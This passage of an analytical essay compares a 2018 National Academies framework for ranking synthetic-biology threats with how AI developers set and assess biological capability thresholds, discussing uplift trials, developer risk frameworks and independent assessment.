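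The language models also dated from mid-2025. Newer models may give better advice, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The result is therefore good evidence about the models Hong and colleagues tested but weaker evidence about current ones.

Novices seem to gain much more from language models on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study of eight sets of biosecurity-related computer tasks, in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This figure is not directly comparable with the 1.4 from the laboratory, because the tasks and measures differ. It also doesn't show how accurate novices were without the models. They could have gone from 5% to about 21%, or from 20% to about 83%.

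The gap between the two studies fits the older argument about tacit knowledge, but some researchers think the need for such knowledge is a weaker barrier than it looks. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis arguing that trials like the one in Cambridge understate the risk, and that current models can give accurate guidance for difficult laboratory work. A novice needs accurate guidance to succeed, but it may not be enough. Another trial, with newer models and more participants, would do more to settle the question than further tests of the models' answers.

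Trials of novices also leave out more capable groups. Suppose AI raises a lone attacker's chance of success from 1% to 4% and a well-funded team's chance from 60% to 70%. The lone attacker's chance quadruples, but it rises by only three percentage points, while the team's rises by ten. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user, so that readers don't apply one group's result to another.

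### How strong is the case for concern?

Peppin and colleagues made the most direct criticism of this field. They wrote in December 2024 that many studies were speculative or used immature methods, and that some researchers had published too little detail for others to check their work. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is nearly two years old and doesn't apply to current models, but several of their criticisms still do.

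Peppin and colleagues' main objection was that researchers had tested only a few of the steps needed for an attack. Besides information, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and has to make, test and release an agent. Evidence that AI helps people find information therefore does not show how much more likely an attack becomes. Peppin and colleagues cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. A model could make millions of people better informed without adding many to that number.

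They wanted researchers to study the whole path, pay more attention to models made specifically for biology, and run experiments with clear comparison groups. Hong and colleagues' trial is a step in this direction, because it had participants do physical work and included a proper comparison group. But it covered only part of the path and used general models.

Experts who write for governments have become more concerned since then, but remain cautious about the evidence. In the October 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, they called it "limited and contested". In February 2026, they wrote that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggested AI could help substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone, but that larger studies were needed to confirm this.

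Stelling and colleagues, who work for the nonprofit SaferAI, judged the frameworks of 12 AI developers against 65 criteria from established risk management. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many developers used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them.

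A defined limit might be that a model should add less than a one in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. A developer could then explain why a certain test score, with certain safeguards, keeps the danger below that limit. Without a limit, outsiders can see that the developer has chosen a threshold but not why it chose that one. However, to estimate the probability, the developer would have to judge how likely somebody is to attempt an attack, as the Department of Homeland Security had tried to do. A precise limit would make the developer's reasoning easier to criticise, but its estimate might still be little more than a guess.

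Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best of the 12 developers on every criterion. It would score 54% overall, so the developers could improve a great deal by copying each other. It would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, the lowest figure for any part of the assessment.

Stelling and colleagues based these scores on what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and they looked more at whether a commitment was present than at whether it was good. They also used a standard that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped to write. Their results are from 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so individual scores may have changed.

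Vague wording in developers' frameworks matters more now that some laws refer to them. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. But many frameworks say only that the company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or will act "as appropriate", and violations of such promises are hard to prove. A company that writes precise thresholds gives regulators more to enforce than a vaguer competitor does, so laws that don't require precise thresholds may discourage companies from writing them.

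## Does the 2018 method parallel dangerous-capability assessment for AI?

The methods for assessing specialised biological AI models derive partly from the 2018 study, whose framework later researchers have explicitly reused. There is little sign that the methods for assessing general models, such as those behind chatbots, derive from it. Developers of general models consider many of the same factors as the 2018 committee, but they reach decisions differently and attach different consequences to them.

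### Who has used the 2018 framework

The clearest successor to the 2018 framework is the 2025 National Academies study of AI tools trained on biological data, whose committee used that framework. The committee thought the framework had addressed the right kind of question, whether a new technology makes it easier to create a biological threat, but that the answers needed revisiting because of AI. Michael Imperiale helped lead both the 2018 and 2025 committees, so the reuse shows continuity more than independent approval. The 2025 study also did not cover general chatbots, the main subject of developers' thresholds.

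The connection to the 2018 method is weaker in later work. Luhachack, Connell and Berger (2026), in *From capability uplift to capability governance*, extend the 2025 committee's "if-then" strategy, in which certain developments trigger a closer look. But they would judge each development by its severity, reversibility and benefit, by confidence in the evidence, and by who is responsible for acting, rather than by the 2018 method's four factors.

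Other citations are narrower. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to convert developers' thresholds into common measures. They cite the 2018 report for the claim that automation could let an actor work more cheaply and with less prior knowledge. They also cite it for the claim that the later stages of a biological attack lack agreed tests for AI, which is odd, because the report came out years before such tests existed. Peppin and colleagues list the 2018 report among their references too.

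Neither the study nor its factors appear in the biological thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which Anterola and colleagues quote word for word. The resemblance may come partly from a shared source. Gryphon Scientific presented its method to the 2018 committee, and OpenAI later used Gryphon's stages of weapon development in its safety report on GPT-5. Learning from the same consultants would probably lead the two groups to ask similar questions without copying each other.

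### Walsh's proposal to update the ranking

The most direct attempt to apply the ranking to AI is a paper that first appeared in January 2024. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, was responding to the 2023 executive order, which required the government to assess how AI could increase biological risk. He called the 2018 report "a viable starting point" and proposed updating it in four steps:

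1. List the organisms of interest.
2. Find existing AI tools that could help someone to engineer the traits that matter in those organisms.
3. Judge how each tool affects the four factors, including narrower elements such as ease of use and expertise.
4. Revise the relative level of concern for each capability where necessary.

Walsh thought this would be most relevant to making existing bacteria and viruses more dangerous, though analysts could adapt the steps to the other capabilities. He accepted that the result would still be relative, because it could show that AI had moved one capability above another but not whether the total danger had grown. He did not carry out the update. He also thanked Gigi Gronvall, a member of the 2018 committee, for comments on the paper, so this line of influence isn't fully independent either.

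Walsh also tried a quantitative method, which makes the 2018 committee's caution seem sensible by comparison. He divided an attack into five steps, from the first idea to delivery, and used data from OpenAI's study of people planning with and without a language model. Experts had scored the accuracy of each participant's answers from 0 to 10. Walsh treated these scores as estimates of the probability of success at each step, multiplied the five probabilities, and repeated the calculation 10,000 times with scores drawn from the data.

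| Group | Average chance of completing all five steps | Assumed deaths if successful | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 0.5% | 100,000 | 500 |
| Internet and language model | 1.7% | 100,000 | 1,700 |

On these figures, the language model adds 1,200 expected deaths, even though OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. A small difference became a large one because the success rates for the five steps are multiplied together. If all five steps were equally hard, the averages would correspond to a success rate of about 35% per step without the model and 44% with it. That gap of nine percentage points, which could be partly chance, more than triples the final result.

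Walsh described the scenario as theoretical and noted that planning an attack differs from carrying one out. Still, the example shows how easily a formula can produce a striking number from weak evidence. Anyone applying the four factors to the same data would have had to explain why a better written answer made an attack more feasible.

### The four factors in AI terms

Each part of the 2018 framework has a rough equivalent in the assessment of AI models.

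| 2018 framework | Closest equivalent in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Usability of the technology | Measured capability of the model | A high test score doesn't show that people can easily use the model |
| Usability as a weapon | Severity of the harm scenario | Developers often fix the severity in advance and test little of the production or delivery |
| Requirements of actors | Uplift for novices or experts | Requirements are a level, while uplift is a change from some baseline |
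| Potential for mitigation | Safeguards | Developers control only some of the defences |
| Bottlenecks and barriers | Capability thresholds | A threshold commits somebody to act |

An AI tool can perform well on a test and still be hard to use. Walsh describes a machine learning method that improved an antibody nearly 29 times as much as a traditional method did. The researchers took more than a year to develop it, and a laboratory could have run many more rounds of ordinary engineering in that time. The version that did best on their first task did worst on a second, very similar one. A test score would reflect the larger improvement, but an analyst using the 2018 framework would also have to consider the year of work and the unreliability.

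Requirements of actors and uplift look like a closer match, but uplift depends on what the model is compared with. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology refers to help beyond the tools available in 2021. Suppose a novice had a 10% chance of completing some task with those tools, a 20% chance with last year's AI models, and has a 22% chance with a new one. The new model adds 12 percentage points against the 2021 baseline but only two against last year's models. A developer that keeps updating its baseline could therefore release many models that each add very little uplift but together add a great deal. Stelling and colleagues found a related problem in several developers' frameworks, which measure risk relative to competitors and could let standards slip across the industry.

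Some thresholds would also be clearer if they separated expertise from resources, as the committee did. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the actors at their lower thresholds by skill, while Google DeepMind describes them by resources. Anterola and colleagues think Google DeepMind's wording implies a similar level of expertise. It may, but a well-funded beginner needs different help from an expert with little money, and a model could be useful to one and almost useless to the other.

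Usability as a weapon has the weakest equivalent in AI assessment. Anthropic's upper threshold refers to damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19, and Google DeepMind's to additional expected harm "at severe scale". These phrases describe how bad the outcome must be, whereas the 2018 committee also asked whether an attacker could produce and deliver an agent and how predictable the results would be. According to Anterola and colleagues, most existing tests of AI cover planning and the parts of later work that depend on information. The stages with potentially the most serious consequences have no generally accepted tests.

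Mitigation in the 2018 framework covers more than safeguards do in AI. A developer can restrict what its model answers, check who uses it and protect it from theft, but it can't stockpile vaccines or inspect every order for synthetic DNA. Some AI companies seem to recognise this, as the Congressional Research Service reports that AI companies were among the signatories of a 2026 open letter asking Congress to require screening of such orders.

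On the other hand, AI assessors can quantify how much a safeguard changes the danger when the capability stays the same, which the 2018 framework leaves vague. Anterola and colleagues multiply a model's expected additional harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access through a developer's service, lower for restricted access, and can be higher if anyone can download the model. Suppose a model would add 100 expected casualties with public access. It would add 20 if access were restricted to approved users with a factor of 0.2, and 150 if it were openly released with a factor of 1.5. The right factors are hard to find, and the ones Anterola and colleagues use in their work on cyberattacks are their own estimates.

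### From barriers to thresholds

The 2018 committee listed what limited each capability so that others could watch for changes. A threshold adds an obligation to act when those changes happen, which should make it much more useful than a list alone.

Luhachack and colleagues propose a more specific response than advising officials to monitor automation. If AI agents become able to turn a general biological goal into a series of computer and laboratory tasks, the researchers would first ask whether the agents can only suggest ideas or can also order materials and control instruments. They would then require human approval before an agent acts outside the computer, and require records that nobody can secretly alter. But they acknowledge that their examples do not establish validated thresholds, and that someone would have to pay for continuous evaluation.

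Developers' thresholds are also less definite than the word "threshold" suggests. Anterola and colleagues report that the April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed a biological threshold. It asks instead for "a compelling argument" that the model doesn't significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. In the same month, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the lower threshold. It also wrote that "many models already" gave significant help on a literal reading of the upper threshold. Anthropic said this reading did not match the risks the policy was meant to address, and that it would probably revise the wording.

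There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, since a developer that followed a badly worded threshold to the letter might spend its effort on the wrong danger. But if the people who apply a threshold first decide what it should have meant, they are making a holistic judgement much like the one behind "moderate" or "highest" in 2018. As with those ratings, an outsider has trouble telling what evidence would have changed the result.

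### Experiments and expert judgement

AI researchers can run controlled trials, whereas the 2018 committee mostly had to rely on informed opinion about what an attacker could do. Trial results can force people to revise a view that a panel might have held for longer if it had only discussed the question. Early studies found that language models did not significantly improve people's plans for a biological attack. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense now cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a weapon when they had access to a frontier model.

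Someone still has to judge how much a stronger plan increases the chance of a successful attack. Anterola and colleagues compare this with cyberattacks, where analysts can check their estimates against records of real breaches. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that no comparable records exist of how often people try, how often they succeed or how much harm follows. The numbers in a biological model are therefore "structured expert priors", meaning organised guesses. Anterola and colleagues decided that the evidence was too limited to set a numerical biological threshold and used their method to identify what evidence was missing.

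The 2018 committee could also draw on experiments from legitimate laboratories, but researchers can design AI trials around the question they want to answer. Such trials replace expert judgement for part of the path to an attack, and assessors still rely on that judgement for the rest.

### Who does the assessing, and who can act

An AI developer can delay, restrict or withdraw its own model, so it is the obvious party to act on an assessment of that model. Thousands of laboratories and companies contribute to synthetic biology, but no one owns it, and a government worried about a capability can't simply recall it.

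This difference is large for a chatbot that runs only on its developer's computers. It shrinks once a developer lets people download a model, and it almost disappears when several products work together. Luhachack and colleagues describe AI in biology as a stack of layers, including datasets, biological models, agents and automated laboratories. Each layer may have a different owner, and the greatest change may come from connecting them. A hospital's dataset, one company's agent and another company's laboratory could together create a dangerous capability even if no single owner had crossed a threshold. Officials would then face much the same problem as the Defense Department did in 2018.

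The independence of the assessors matters more. The 2018 committee was an outside panel with one disclosed conflict of interest. AI developers largely test their own models, often with private tests that outsiders can't repeat. A developer that finds its model dangerous has to pay for safeguards and may have to delay a product. If a competitor uses weaker tests, the careful company is also at a competitive disadvantage. Anterola and colleagues want shared minimum thresholds partly to reduce this pressure.

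Internal checks could compensate for some of this, but few developers had committed to them. When Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers' frameworks in 2025, the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and seven of the 12 scored 0% on internal audit.

One advantage of self-assessment is that the developer knows how it trained the model and can examine it before release, without the safeguards that outsiders encounter. The 2018 committee had no comparable view of any attacker or of the most secret commercial work. The best arrangement would probably give independent assessors the same access as the developer, since even an impartial panel may reach the wrong conclusions if it sees only public information.

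### Orders, thresholds and timing

The 2018 ranking set no consequence for any position in it, so the Defense Department could respond to a "highest" rating with a new programme, another study or nothing. AI developers' capability thresholds are meant to attach a set response to a result, though not every framework has them. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found that nine of 12 published policies contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

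Thresholds also lose information that a ranking keeps. Suppose five models have all crossed the same threshold, one narrowly and one by a wide margin. They all get the same label, so an official with time to examine only two can't tell from the label where to start. A ranking would help, but it would take a higher threshold to show that all five had become more dangerous, so neither method can fully replace the other.

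The 2018 ranking seems never to have had a full update, whereas developers normally test important new AI models because each release requires a decision by a deadline. This is a clear improvement, but each test assesses a model at only one point in time, and people can make a released model more capable by connecting it to new software. Stelling and colleagues point out that safeguards may need updating even when the model itself has not changed. Sabra and colleagues, whose experts ranked biological dangers for a 2026 study, propose a continuing cycle of identifying, assessing and addressing risks, which would suit both fields better than waiting for the next report or product.

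### Weaknesses that both methods share

Neither method shows who wants to cause harm. The 2018 committee gave reasons for leaving intent out, and the 2025 National Academies committee added another. If officials treat a technical ability as evidence of bad intent, they may restrict research that is useful against natural disease.

This is a good reason to assess capability separately, but judging the size of the danger eventually requires both. Anterola and colleagues calculate risk as the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They give no figure for the number of attempts in biology. If a model doubles the chance of success but nobody tries, the expected harm stays at zero. If it also leads more people to try, the expected harm could rise much faster than the test results suggest.

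Having a capability is also different from completing an attack. Suppose an attack has three stages, with success rates of 50%, 10% and 2%. The chance of completing all three is 0.1%. An AI model that made the first stage certain to succeed would raise that chance only to 0.2%, while one that raised the last stage from 2% to 20% would raise it to 1%. A test of only the first stage would therefore miss the improvement in the last stage, which matters more here.

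The same arithmetic can make an attack look less likely than it is when there is more than one way to complete a stage. If an attacker has two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Anterola and colleagues warn that models of an attack with only one route per stage underestimate the danger. They also think AI and automation are weakening some of the physical barriers, so an assessor who relies on a difficult final stage has to keep checking that it is still difficult.

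Both methods can miss dangers that nobody has listed. The 2018 committee assessed 12 capabilities that seemed obvious to its members. According to Stelling and colleagues, most AI developers score near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and concentrate on fixed categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. As part of the remedy, Stelling and colleagues suggest open-ended red-teaming, which the 2018 committee had rejected as a basis for its ranking.

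### What each field could borrow

The most useful practice AI assessors could adopt from the 2018 study is public comparison by an independent panel, which would cover every developer and the defences outside developers' control. Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that developers and policymakers still had no clear, consistently applied boundaries around which AI model capabilities create the greatest biological risks. A panel could start by describing perhaps a dozen such capabilities in general terms, judging each on the four factors and stating what currently limits it. Developers would still run the tests, but they would have a shared account of what the tests should cover. A company that tested only the easy parts would then find it harder to imply that it had examined the whole danger.

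The panel would probably disagree about some of the order, and parts of its list would soon be out of date. This is a weaker objection than it seems, because developers already disagree about which capabilities matter, and outsiders currently have to infer that disagreement from the wording of developers' policies.

Biodefense planners could borrow the controlled trial to measure how much a lack of practical skill hinders attackers. A government could choose a few harmless laboratory tasks that represent important barriers and have groups with different training attempt them every two years. A rising success rate would show that a barrier was weakening, whether because of AI, better equipment or clearer instructions.

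Walsh suggests also measuring how many design-build-test rounds a project needs with and without AI. If ordinary medical projects used to need ten rounds and now need four, planners could compare that figure with later ones. In 2024 Walsh found too little published evidence for a general estimate, partly because developers of AI tools usually compare results after the same number of rounds and don't continue the traditional method until it matches the AI-assisted results.

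Planners could also decide in advance how to respond if each barrier weakens. For example, they could have an agency reassess the relevant capability within six months if a certain success rate doubled. This would make the 2018 approach less discretionary without requiring anyone to estimate the probability of an attack.

### Where the analogy misleads

The strongest objection to the comparison is that "capability" means different things in the two fields. In the 2018 study it means an actor's ability to produce and use a harmful agent, while in AI it usually means what a model can do, which may contribute only a little to that ability. Someone who remembers the 2018 ranking and reads that a model has a "high biological capability" could conclude that the model makes an attack possible, when the developer may have meant only that it could not rule out the model giving a novice meaningful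 help. The factor-by-factor comparison partly corrects this by showing how many other conditions an attacker has to meet, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only the two labels.

The comparison could also lead people to credit each method with a strength of the other. A company that describes its private assessment in the committee's terms might appear to have had an independent review. An official might assume that trials support the 2018 ranking because trials are common in AI, but the committee ran none.

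The analogy is weakest for dangers that don't involve a human attacker. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for biology includes a model that could complete the whole process without human intervention. The 2018 questions about an actor's skills, money and facilities make little sense if the actor is software, although the questions about harm and defences would still apply. Developers also track AI systems that automate AI research itself, which could worsen many dangers at once. Anterola and colleagues propose measuring the normal rate of AI progress and checking whether a new model breaks the trend, rather than tracing a path from such systems to a particular harm. The four factors offer almost no help with that test.
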